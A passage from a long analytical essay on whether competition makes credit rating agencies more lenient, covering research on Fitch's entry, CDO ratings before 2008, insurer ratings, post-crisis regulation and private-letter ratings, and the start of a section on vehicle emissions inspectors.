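There is good evidence that the label has a value of its own. When the SEC recognised Dominion Bond Rating Service in 2003, the Canadian agency's ratings began to affect bond yields in cases where official status mattered. Jeon and Lovo report that the effect was strongest around the investment-grade line. A paper from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, describes deals in which agencies, for a fee, helped banks and insurers sort their poorly performing securities into new portfolios and then rated those portfolios. The institutions still held the same securities, but the overall ratings improved and their capital requirements fell.

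### When competition disciplines certifiers

Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* (2014) that the rules are the main problem and that concern about who pays is largely a distraction. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even if the issuer pays, although issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. The paper discloses that Cooley had served on the board of managers of S&P's ratings business and was a consultant to the company. The argument still deserves an answer on its merits, but the model assumes that an assessment reveals a borrower's type completely, so a wrong rating can never be an honest mistake. With complex securities, honest agencies also make large errors, so a lax agency can more easily pass off its wrong ratings as honest mistakes.

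In an earlier model of banks that recommend their own products to investors, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro found that competition unambiguously reduced the incentive to oversell, because the banks had to show customers how their products differed and honest advice helped them do so. Ratings work differently because an issuer can buy from both agencies. Two good ratings may be better than one, so an agency can make a sale without winning investors away from its rival.

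The number of competitors may also matter. Most theoretical models compare one agency with two. Schorno cites an exception by Stefan Hirth, in which the effect of another entrant depends on how many agencies already exist, and a perfectly competitive market can end up with only truthful agencies. Jeon and Lovo conclude from their survey that theory gives no clear answer on whether more competition is beneficial.

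They do identify conditions under which reputation can produce truthful ratings. A high rating must not earn the agency much more than a low one, which is the reasoning behind proposals for up-front fees. The agency's own information must be fairly reliable, and it must not be under too much pressure to build a reputation quickly. Informed issuers must also not already regard the agency as very strict, because it may then lower its standards to attract weaker issuers.

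Competition is most likely to raise standards where good clients want a strict certifier. A lenient agency may give a strong insurer and a mediocre one the same grade, so the strong insurer gains from a stricter grade that sets it apart. According to research that Jeon and Lovo cite, S&P applied tougher standards than A. M. Best when it entered the market for insurers' ratings, which A. M. Best had dominated. This strategy works only if customers notice the difference and care about it. If a rule treats an A from either agency as equivalent, a strong insurer gains much less from the stricter agency, and a weak insurer has a strong reason to choose the more lenient one.

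## Did competition lower rating standards before 2008?

In theory, competition could either lower rating standards or raise them, so economists looked for markets that had gained a competitor. The corporate bond market gained one in the late 1990s, when Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's.

### Fitch's entry into corporate bonds

Fitch is almost as old as S&P and Moody's, but it stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with one agency in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real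 estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport. If competition erodes standards, the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings should have fallen most in the industries where Fitch gained most.

Becker and Milbourn compared industries from 1995 to 2006, adjusting for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year. They measured the quality of the two older agencies' ratings in three ways.

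Becker and Milbourn found that when Fitch's share of ratings in an industry rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), S&P's ratings of companies in that industry rose by 0.19 notch on average, equivalent to raising one company in five by a notch. When they compared each company only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the effect shrank to one company in nine and was only marginally significant. For individual bonds, the effect was equivalent to raising one bond in 17 by a notch. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

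They also used about 111,000 bond trades by insurance companies to check how closely ratings matched investors' view of risk. The link between better ratings and lower yields was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch's share was 31% (the 75th percentile) than in those where it was 13% (the 25th percentile).

The last measure was how well ratings predicted default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade. Where it was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The published coefficients imply that most of this change came from companies rated below investment grade, whose predicted default rate fell from about 2.4% to 1.0%, while the rate for investment-grade companies rose from 0.3% to 0.5%. These figures are not adjusted for year or industry, and because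 Fitch's share grew over time, they partly reflect differences between earlier and later years. With adjustments for year, industry and company accounts, the power of ratings to predict default still falls by almost two thirds over the same range of Fitch's share. But the sample contains fewer than 200 defaults, only about 40 of them by investment-grade companies.

Shopping can hardly explain these results. S&P and Moody's rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a disappointed company could add a rating from Fitch but could not drop the other two. Companies seemed to turn to Fitch when S&P and Moody's had given them low ratings. That pattern would make the older agencies' ratings look lower where Fitch was active, but Becker and Milbourn found they were higher. They concluded that competition had probably reduced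 the future profits that gave S&P and Moody's a reason to protect their reputations.

### The dispute over the Fitch result

Fitch did not choose its industries at random. Suppose new long-term contracts make electricity companies safer, and Fitch hires more electricity analysts because it expects these companies to borrow more. Ratings in the industry and Fitch's share of it would both rise, though neither caused the other. Adjusting for permanent differences between industries would not correct for this, because the contracts changed the industry over time.

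Becker and Milbourn looked for such changes and found that Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's borrowing, its profitability or the number of ratings issued. They also predicted Fitch's growth in each industry from its 1995 share alone, since Fitch tended to grow fastest where it had started small. Using predicted instead of actual growth gave a larger effect, equivalent to raising the ratings of about half of companies by one notch. They advise readers to trust the direction of this effect more than its size. The method fails if the industries where Fitch started small also became safer for other reasons.

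Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reached the opposite conclusion, that competition had not inflated ratings. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for industry influences that researchers cannot observe directly.

Corporate bonds are the cleanest test of catering because issuers had so little opportunity to shop for ratings. Becker and Milbourn's findings, if right, would mean that a third agency was enough to loosen the standards of two long-established ones, whereas Bae, Kang and Wang's would mean that concern for reputation withstood the new competition, at least for fairly simple securities. Even by Becker and Milbourn's figures, a typical rise in Fitch's market share inflated ratings by at most about half a notch.

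Later evidence from other countries favours Becker and Milbourn's side. *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (Hung, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) studied S&P's ratings of 3,714 companies in 27 developed markets between 1994 and 2016. A one-standard-deviation rise in S&P's market share in a region preceded a fall in its ratings of about 0.6 notch in the United States and 1.3 notches elsewhere. The paper's best evidence on cause comes from Japan. In 2007 the SEC officially recognised a local agency, Japan Credit Rating Agency, under a new law unrelated to how S&P and Moody's rated Japanese companies. The two global agencies lost market share in Japan, and their ratings of Japanese companies became more generous relative to their ratings of companies elsewhere in the region.

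However, a stricter rating may be less accurate. Hung and colleagues found that S&P would have rated an American company with the same finances 2.6 notches lower in 2016 than in 1994, though default rates had not risen. Firms with unexpectedly low ratings went on to borrow less. A dominant agency may protect its reputation by being too harsh, because investors blame it when a bond defaults but seldom notice when a sound company pays too much interest.

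The effect of competition may also depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt between 2000 and 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the Canadian agency DBRS did, even though DBRS appeared relatively lenient.

### How a CDO obtained its AAA rating

Corporate bond ratings held up fairly well in the crisis, but ratings in structured finance failed badly, especially those of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling claims on the pool, called slices. The bottom slice absorbs the first losses, and the top slice loses money only when the slices below it have nothing left, so it can be much safer than the loans in the pool. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang,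 2009) examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The average asset in their pools was rated BB-plus, just below investment grade, yet AAA slices made up three quarters of the average deal.

To decide how large the AAA slice could be, an agency simulated the pool's losses many times and found the loss rate that the pool would exceed only in extremely rare cases. Fitch, for instance, allowed a 0.08% chance of exceeding it over seven years. If that loss rate was 30%, the lower slices had to make up at least 30% of the pool to absorb the losses, and the other 70% could be AAA.

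The result was very sensitive to the assumed correlation between defaults. Suppose a $500 million pool contains many similar loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and lenders lose 60% of the value of a loan that defaults. The expected loss is 6%, or $30 million. The Vasicek formula, a simplified alternative to the agencies' simulations, gives the share of loans that default in a one-in-a-thousand bad outcome as

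Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + 3.09√ρ) / √(1 − ρ))

where p is each loan's chance of default, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.20, 54% of the loans default in that outcome and the pool loses 33% of its value, so at most 67% of the deal can be AAA. With a correlation of 0.10, 37% of the loans default, the pool loses 22%, and 78% can be AAA. Changing this one number creates about $50 million of extra AAA securities from the same loans, and the expected loss is still $30 million.

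The agencies gave arrangers the software free of charge, so arrangers could run these calculations themselves and often knew what the model would allow before they asked for a rating.

### Ratings that went beyond the model

Griffin and Tang used data from one of the three large agencies to compare the share of each deal that the agency's model allowed to be rated AAA with the share that the agency approved. The approved share was larger in 84% of deals, and on average the agency added 12.1 percentage points. The additions were largest in deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share. In the 20% of deals with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the 20% with the highest results, the model allowed 85.3% and the agency added almost nothing.

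The adjustments were not explained by features that could justify an agency's departure from its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades by July 2009. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), adds that the adjustments enlarged AAA slices by increasing amounts over time.

The agency also departed from its published standard for default risk. Until April 2007, about nine in ten AAA slices met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the slices it rated AAA would have been BBB on average. By July 2009, only 37% of the AAA ratings in the sample were still in place.

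This is strong evidence that the agency was lenient, but weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because an agency without rivals might also have been too optimistic during the housing boom. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers needed to compare two agencies' judgements of the same deals.

### Shopping or catering?

If agencies were honest and issuers hid their worse ratings, securities with only one rating should have done worse than those with two. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that, among the asset-backed securities that 534 CDOs held, agencies more often downgraded those with only one rating. But they doubted that shopping had caused the collapse in ratings, since most of the securities had two or three ratings.

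Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied the slices that CDOs themselves sold. Their sample of 2,790 CDOs included AAA slices worth $1.8 trillion. About 85% of this amount had ratings from both Moody's and S&P. When both had rated a slice and at least one called it AAA, the other agreed 96% of the time. Investors valued the second opinion, accepting yields 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points lower on deals that both agencies had rated. On a typical deal, a reduction of 0.04 points was worth about $1.5 million, three times the fee for a rating.

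Yet deals with two ratings did worse. After adjusting for deal type, year and initial yield, Griffin and colleagues found that deals rated by only one of the two agencies had about 0.37 times the odds of an event of default (a formal notice that a deal has broken one of its contractual conditions) compared with deals rated by both. Shopping alone would produce the opposite result. However, only about one deal in nine had a single rating, and these deals may have differed in ways the adjustments missed.

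A smaller sample of 716 CDOs provided a more direct test because it included both agencies' assumptions. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57%. In a common model, these differences changed the size of the AAA slice by 10.5%. But the agencies usually approved AAA slices of the same size, so at least one of them must have departed from its own calculations.

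The agencies adjusted their results toward those of the more lenient agency. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P raised its own result by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions about the loans would have allowed a slice 10% larger, Moody's raised its result by 3.5%. An agency that ignored its competitor would have had no reason to make these adjustments. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but the investment bank arranging the deal worked with both and could tell one what the other would approve.

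Larger adjustments predicted more severe downgrades by both agencies. If each agency had been adjusting for a real strength of the deal that its rival's model captured and its own did not, the adjusted deals should have held up well. The downgrades also evidently reflected each agency's initial doubts, since S&P downgraded a deal further than Moody's did if S&P had first considered the pool riskier, and vice versa.

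Several differences could explain why Benmelech and Dlugosz found signs of shopping and Griffin and colleagues did not. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities that CDOs bought, while Griffin and colleagues studied those that CDOs sold. Benmelech and Dlugosz's data also ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, whereas the later study followed ratings until June 2010. The type of loan does not explain the difference, because Griffin and colleagues got the same result for CDOs backed by asset-backed securities alone.

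Both findings may be correct. The arranger of a CDO often promised investors in advance that particular agencies would rate the top slice AAA. It then could not simply drop a reluctant agency, so it had reason to press that agency to agree. For lower-rated mortgage securities, where a single rating was more common, the evidence on losses from He and colleagues, described earlier, also points to shopping.

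### What people inside the agencies said

Former managers at Moody's described this pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress. In testimony that Griffin and colleagues quote, Eric Kolchinsky said that while he was in charge of rating US CDOs of asset-backed securities, he could refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and still obtained the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former manager, said arrangers were willing to threaten to drop an agency to win an argument.

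In a 2007 memorandum discussed in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, suggested that competition might penalise good ratings instead of encouraging them. He wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. McDaniel had an interest in this view because new competitors would hurt his company, and in 2002 he had warned the SEC that new agencies tend to attract issuers by offering higher ratings. But the memorandum also concerned the conduct of established agencies, including his own.

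S&P denied lowering its standards. Its president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had done so to please issuers. Griffin and Tang note that the SEC examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In one, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but said a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia that business interests had biased its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. The settlement did not include a finding that S&P had broken the law.

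### A stricter competitor in insurance

For decades A.M. Best was almost the only agency that rated the financial strength of American insurers. S&P entered the market at the end of the 1980s. It had full ratings on 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and on more than 250 by the end of the decade. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) found that S&P attracted these insurers with tougher standards than A.M. Best's.

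Their explanation begins with the breadth of A.M. Best's grades. Suppose A.M. Best gives an A to every insurer that scores between 70 and 80 for financial strength. Customers who see only the grade will treat each of these insurers as a 75, which undervalues one that scores 78. If S&P offers an A only to insurers that score between 75 and 80, an insurer that scores 72 won't qualify, but the one that scores 78 can buy this second rating and customers will treat it as a 77.5. They will also be more certain of its strength, because the range of possible scores is half as wide.

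A lenient newcomer would have had little to sell to these customers. Suppose A.M. Best gave an A to insurers that scored 70 or more, and the newcomer gave one to those that scored 65 or more. An insurer with a B from A.M. Best and an A from the newcomer would reveal that it scored between 65 and 70, and one that already had an A from A.M. Best would gain nothing from a second.

Doherty and colleagues tested this explanation by using public financial data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. An insurer had to be safer to get a grade from S&P than to get a similar one from A.M. Best. They then separated the effect of S&P's standards from the effect of which insurers chose to apply. Within each of A.M. Best's grades, the insurers that sought a rating from S&P were stronger than average. A.M. Best responded to its new rival by disclosing more information.

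The result depends on estimates of insolvency risk, since nobody can directly observe what grade an insurer deserved. The theory also assumes that an agency can commit to its published scale, which rules out catering to clients. It explains why an agency might choose a strict standard when it enters a market, but it doesn't show that the agency will keep to that standard when an important client objects.

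### Why insurers wanted a strict agency and CDO arrangers did not

A strict grade set strong insurers apart from weaker ones, but the arranger of a CDO could redesign its product to fit the standard. If a pool was safer than an AAA rating required, the arranger could enlarge the AAA slice until it only just qualified. The arranger then had no extra safety to advertise, and no grade above AAA existed to show it. A stricter agency would allow only a smaller AAA slice, making the deal less profitable.

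Companies that issue ordinary bonds are more like insurers, since they cannot easily adjust their own quality to a grade. But rules that treat all recognised agencies alike reduce their reward for earning a grade from a stricter agency. Still, they could not punish S&P or Moody's by withholding a deal, because both would publish a rating anyway and could base it on public accounts. A CDO arranger could stop an agency from rating a deal by withholding the details of the pool. This may be why the effect of competition on corporate ratings was small enough for economists to dispute, while the AAA ratings of CDOs were several notches too high.

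Businesses that bought liability cover also paid attention to an insurer's financial strength, because they might need it to pay a large claim years later. Brokers often refused to recommend an insurer with a grade below A-minus from A.M. Best. Households that bought car or home insurance cared less, because state guarantee funds protected them if the insurer failed. Doherty and colleagues' model predicts less demand for a strict second rating among insurers that serve such households.

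## Credit ratings since the 2008 crisis

Governments in the United States and Europe rewrote the rules for rating agencies after the crisis. As *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) recounts, a 2006 US law had given the SEC more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or the methods behind them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept that bar but created an Office of Credit Ratings within the SEC to examine each recognised agency every year. It also required agencies to disclose more about their methods and track records, and to keep salespeople out of rating decisions.

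Dodd-Frank lowered the standard that investors must meet when they accuse an agency of recklessly failing to investigate a security. Another clause would have made agencies liable as experts whenever an issuer quoted their ratings in the registration documents for a public bond, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. SEC rules required those documents to disclose the ratings of asset-backed bonds, so public sales of such bonds stalled in July 2010 until the SEC waived the requirement, first for six months and then indefinitely.

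SEC Rule 17g-5, as amended in 2009, requires an arranger of a structured finance deal to post the data it gives its hired rating agency on a password-protected website. Rival agencies can use the data to publish their own ratings, so in principle an arranger can no longer stop a strict agency from rating a deal by withholding details of the asset pool. However, agencies have published few such ratings, since nobody pays them for the work.

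The European Union went further, requiring issuers of structured products to hire at least two agencies. Agencies must also disclose which products they saw for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer then hired someone else. Sangiorgi and Spatt's model suggests that such disclosure could help, because an issuer gains nothing by hiding a bad rating once investors know which agencies it approached.

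Issuers still choose and pay their agencies under both sets of rules. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2010) credited both sides with major steps towards accountability but asked whether those steps addressed the causes of the failure. Congress had the SEC study a system for assigning agencies to issuers, but the SEC never introduced one.

### New agencies in structured finance

New agencies entered structured finance just after the established ones had lost much of their reputation there. Sean Flynn and Andra Ghent found in *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (2018) that the newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies, especially to interest-only slices, which receive interest from a pool of loans but no repayment of principal. As the newcomers gained market share, the established agencies' ratings generally became more generous too.

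S&P had entered insurance ratings with tougher standards, but arrangers, unlike strong insurers, have little use for a strict grade. Higher ratings are not always less accurate, however. The established agencies had reason to be harsh after 2008, and some of the newcomers' optimism may have been justified.

In January 2015 the SEC brought its first enforcement cases against one of the large agencies, mainly over S&P's ratings of securities backed by commercial mortgages. S&P had told investors that it tested whether a property's income would cover loan payments well above their current level. In 2011 its analysts instead used an average of those higher payments and the actual ones, which made the loans look safer and allowed larger AAA slices. Arrangers stopped hiring S&P after it withdrew from a deal that summer because of questions about its method. The SEC found that S&P tried to return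 to the market in 2012 with new criteria and a misleading article claiming that securities it rated AAA could survive a slump as bad as the Great Depression.

S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million to the SEC and another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. It also agreed not to rate the most common kind of new commercial mortgage deal for a year. The SEC's enforcement director said S&P had loosened its criteria to obtain business. But the case depended on the difference between the method S&P published and the one it used. The SEC may not set rating standards, so it would have had much less to object to if an agency had openly adopted a more lenient method.

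### How a rating sets an insurer's capital

Investors in commercial mortgage securities could read the ratings, but in the last few years US life insurers have bought many more bonds with private-letter ratings, which agencies show only to the issuer and selected investors. Contracts strictly limit disclosure to anyone else, according to *Private Credit Characteristics* by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). US states coordinate insurance regulation through the NAIC.

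Insurers must hold capital, a reserve of their own money, in case their investments lose value. For each bond, the regulator calculates a capital charge by multiplying the bond's value by a percentage that depends on its rating. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that until 2021 ratings were grouped into only six bands, each with its own percentage. Every bond from AAA to A-minus had a charge of 0.39%, so insurers preferred the riskiest bonds in each band. A reform replaced the six bands with twenty, and the charge is now 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A-minus. For an insurer holding the whole $100 million bond from the running example, rated A-minus, the reform would have raised the charge from $390,000 to $1.02 million.

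An insurer's capital charge on a bond rises more steeply at lower ratings. It is about $1.5 million for a $100 million bond rated BBB and more than twice that for one rated BB-plus, two notches lower, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. The insurer can pay the capital it saves through higher ratings to its owners or use it to grow.

Dodd-Frank required federal regulators to stop relying on agencies' ratings, but the states regulate insurance and still use them. A rating from an approved agency normally sets the capital charge on an insurer's security automatically, and private ratings count the same as public ones. The security is then exempt from review by the NAIC's own Securities Valuation Office. Roughly 80% of insurers' fixed-income securities use this exemption, according to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit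 Market Grows* (2025).

An insurer therefore has reason to want a high rating even if its own analysts think the bond deserves less. It shares the issuer's interest in an inflated rating, whereas the standard account of issuer-pays treats the investor as the victim of one. The policyholders, who depend on the insurer to pay their claims decades later, never see the rating.

### The insurance commissioners' comparison

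The NAIC's analysts compared its valuation office's grades for bonds with the private-letter ratings the same bonds later received. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that, of the 109 such bonds in 2023, about 97% got a better grade from the rating agency. The average difference was 2.74 notches, up from 2.375 in 2020. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that small agencies' ratings averaged 3.01 notches higher than the office's and large agencies' 1.9 notches higher, and that 17 of the bonds moved up to investment grade.

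These bonds don't represent private ratings well, because an insurer has little reason to replace the office's grade with a worse one. That selection would produce some of the gap even if everyone were honest, as it does in rating shopping. But if insurers switched whenever the private rating was higher, the agency and the office would each have to make independent errors of typically about 2.4 notches to explain the whole 2.74-notch gap this way. Smaller errors could explain it if insurers switched only when they had a lot to gain. The comparison also doesn't show whose ratings were right, since the office may be too strict.

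The NAIC removed the report from its website on 15 May 2025. It said in a notice (NAIC, 2025) that the report needed "further editorial work to clarify the analysis" and that others might misconstrue or misuse the information. It did not identify any error in the notice. The industry had objected to the findings. The NAIC had not published a revised version by June 2026, according to The Royal Gazette.

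Fitch nevertheless used the findings in a report. KBRA (Kroll Bond Rating Agency), one of the main providers of private ratings, accused Fitch of trying to win market share. Fitch replied that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions. Fitch had a commercial interest in exposing a lenient rival, which is how competition is supposed to discipline certifiers. But a rival cannot inspect the private rating letters for individual bonds, so Fitch had to rely on the regulator's averages.

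### Do privately rated bonds lose more?

In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, warned that ratings on private loans held by US insurers may have been systematically inflated. Harris and Healy (2025) reported in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* that the warning came in a paper on the risk of fire sales during a financial crisis, and that smaller agencies had gained market share by providing private-letter ratings.

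In their working paper *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School looked for the effect in insurers' losses. They used the annual filings in which life insurers list their bonds and mark the privately rated ones. Privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to about 12% of the insurers' bond portfolios.

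Li, Oh and Ricciardi measure losses by impairment, which an insurer records when it no longer expects to recover what it paid for a bond. Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to become impaired as publicly rated bonds of the same grade, yet agencies downgraded them less often. Impairment rates were below 1% in both groups, but these were fairly good years for borrowers. The researchers estimate that private ratings are two to three notches too high compared with public ones. If capital charges reflected this, insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital, or roughly 0.9% of their privately rated holdings.

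Morningstar DBRS, another large provider of private ratings, called the conclusions "severely flawed" and objected that the study treats all agencies alike. DBRS and KBRA both say they apply the same standards to private and public ratings. KBRA's detailed reply, by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), makes several fair points. An impairment is an accounting judgement, not a default, and the study counts a loss of one dollar the same as a loss of millions. The study also infers the two-notch gap from impairments rather than observing it directly, then applies it to every private rating, although the strongest results concern bonds below investment grade, which make up only about a tenth of the privately rated portfolio.

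Accounting may also have the opposite effect, making losses on private bonds look too low. Insurers have some discretion over when to record an impairment, and they can delay more easily when a bond has no market price to check their valuations against.

Cox and colleagues also argue that the capital shortfall is trivial. An earlier version of the study put it at about $4 billion, or half a percent of the industry's capital, which would lower the average capital ratio from 868% to 830%. This suggests that inflated ratings alone do not threaten the industry as a whole. But the ratings may still be inaccurate, and an industry average can hide weak companies. Some insurance affiliates of investment firms such as Apollo, Blackstone and KKR have private ratings on more than 20% of their rated portfolios.

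### Bonds from the same borrower

Gschossmann and colleagues compared bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter, because privately rated borrowers might be riskier in ways that a grade misses. After they adjusted for maturity and contract terms, capital charges averaged about 1.9 percentage points lower on the privately rated bonds than on the publicly rated ones. The charge on an A-minus bond is 1.02%, so this average must largely reflect bonds with much lower ratings, where each notch changes the charge more. When a bond switched from a public to a private rating, its charge also fell.

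Two bonds from the same company can still differ in risk. Privately rated bonds more often have collateral, which can justify a better rating. A statistical adjustment may not capture how good that collateral is. But investors did not treat privately rated bonds as safer. Among bonds with the same rating, the privately rated ones yielded about 0.95 percentage points more, roughly the usual difference between BBB and BB bonds.

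Investors may also demand a higher yield because a bond is hard to sell, a risk that credit ratings do not measure. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separated this risk from the risk of default. Privately rated bonds yielded 1.26 percentage points more at purchase, and their prices were far more sensitive to sales, so some of the premium reflected the difficulty of selling. But their default rate was also 0.5 percentage points higher than that of comparable public bonds, which corresponds to ratings inflated by about one notch. Among investment-grade bonds the difference was 1.3 points, or three notches. This weakens KBRA's argument that the problem is largely confined to bonds below investment grade.

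Gschossmann and colleagues found that insurers whose capital charges rose most under the 2021 reform bought more privately rated bonds afterwards, especially if they were short of capital. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to the reform raised the privately rated share of an insurer's bonds by 0.77 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.57% before the reform. These insurers' portfolios became safer according to their ratings, but adjusting for inflated ratings removed about half of the improvement. Drexler and Polacek found that large insurers had begun to buy privately rated bonds by 2018, soon after the NAIC proposed the new charges. Keeping borrowers' information confidential, the motive the industry gives, would not by itself explain why insurers facing higher charges bought more than the rest.

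Drexler and Polacek also say that the investor pays for a private rating, though KBRA's disclosures list issuers and underwriters among those who pay it. Earlier research found that investor-paid ratings were more conservative than issuer-paid ones, but there is no reason to expect this difference when the investor also wants a generous rating.

### Competition or secrecy?

These studies give good evidence that private ratings are more lenient than public ones, though the size of the gap is uncertain. They do not show how much of the leniency comes from competition. The Columbia data do not identify the agency behind each rating, so the losses could come from one very lenient agency or from several slightly lenient ones. Private ratings also differ from public ones in ways besides the choice of agency. They are not disclosed to the market, and the buyer gains capital relief from a high grade.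 A single agency without rivals might be lenient under the same conditions, as the model by Opp and colleagues implies.

Some evidence points to competition. The three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by smaller agencies rose from roughly 2,000 to 7,000, according to IMF figures that Institutional Investor reported. The smaller agencies were also more generous in the withdrawn NAIC comparison. Insurers may have chosen these agencies for their leniency, or the agencies may have specialised in complex bonds on which honest opinions differ more.

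Secrecy also seems to matter. More than 96% of the privately rated holdings in the Columbia study had no public rating at the same time. Among bonds with both kinds of rating, the difference in impairments disappeared, according to Credit Benchmark's *The Transparency Gap in Private Markets*. Credit Benchmark sells an alternative to agencies' ratings, and KBRA objects that very few bonds had both. Borrowers willing to publish a rating may also be sounder than others. A cleaner test would compare named agencies' ratings of similar private bonds before and after a new competitor arrived.

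### Regulators' response

The NAIC began by requiring insurers to submit their private-letter ratings, starting with the 2019 filings, and since 2022 it has also required the rating agency's written reasons. From 2024, an insurer that could not supply the reasons had to treat the bond as CCC-rated, with a capital charge of 23.8%. Even with this information, the NAIC generally had to accept the agency's grade.

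In August 2024 the NAIC adopted a procedure for challenging individual ratings. It was due to start in January 2026, but KBRA reported that it was delayed. It was operational by August 2026, according to NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026). The valuation office can flag a rating, ask insurers for information and make its own assessment. A group of state regulators then decides whether to reject the rating for capital purposes. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, expect regulators to use this power only in the most egregious cases.

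The procedure is better suited to catching extreme ratings than general leniency. The office may seek to remove a rating only if it differs from the office's own grade by at least three notches, so an agency that rated every bond two notches too high would never reach the threshold. If regulators reject a rating, the insurer may use one from another approved agency. This makes sense if the first agency made an isolated mistake, but it also lets the insurer shop for a replacement.

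A second reform, a proposed framework for the agencies themselves, would test each agency's ratings and could exclude firms with persistent problems. Sonnichsen and colleagues acknowledge that the NAIC has no criteria for approving an agency beyond its registration with the SEC. At the August meeting, regulators sent the proposal back for revision. Pacific Credit Rating, which the SEC had recognised in January, was asking for NAIC approval, and NAIC staff recommended waiting until the framework was finished.

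In 2023 the NAIC decided to assess collateralised loan obligations (CDOs backed by company loans) with its own model instead of credit agencies' ratings. It postponed the change several times. In 2026, after a study by the American Academy of Actuaries, it moved to keep using the agencies' ratings with revised capital charges.

Pressure for stricter supervision continued into the autumn. In September the NAIC defended its oversight of insurers' private credit in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Insurance Journal, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*, 2026). It was also planning new checks on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance (Rodriguez, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, 2026). ICLE, a US research centre, warns in a white paper that overly conservative rules could restrict useful investments and raise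 costs without making insurers safer. In October life insurers opposed a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities (St. Clair, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, 2026).

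## Vehicle inspectors and pollution auditors

The studies of private ratings could not separate the effect of competition from the effect of secrecy. Vehicle inspection is a better test of competition, because one state may have thousands of stations doing the same job with varying numbers of competitors nearby. An inspector also gives only a pass or a fail, as somebody vetting a researcher usually would. Small changes in the pass rate can matter a lot. If 7% of cars should fail and inspectors fail only 6%, the pass rate rises by just one percentage point, but one in seven of the cars that should fail stays on the road unrepaired.

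### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to test cars' emissions, and owners choose which station to use. The state sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied, so a station cannot attract customers with a discount. But a repair shop can earn far more from a loyal customer than from the test. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost about $2,200 a year, and shops typically kept half of their revenue from such work as gross margin.

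Failing a car may bring in repair work, but the owner can take the car elsewhere for a new test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners were 11% less likely to return to a station the following year if it had failed their car. Stations with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

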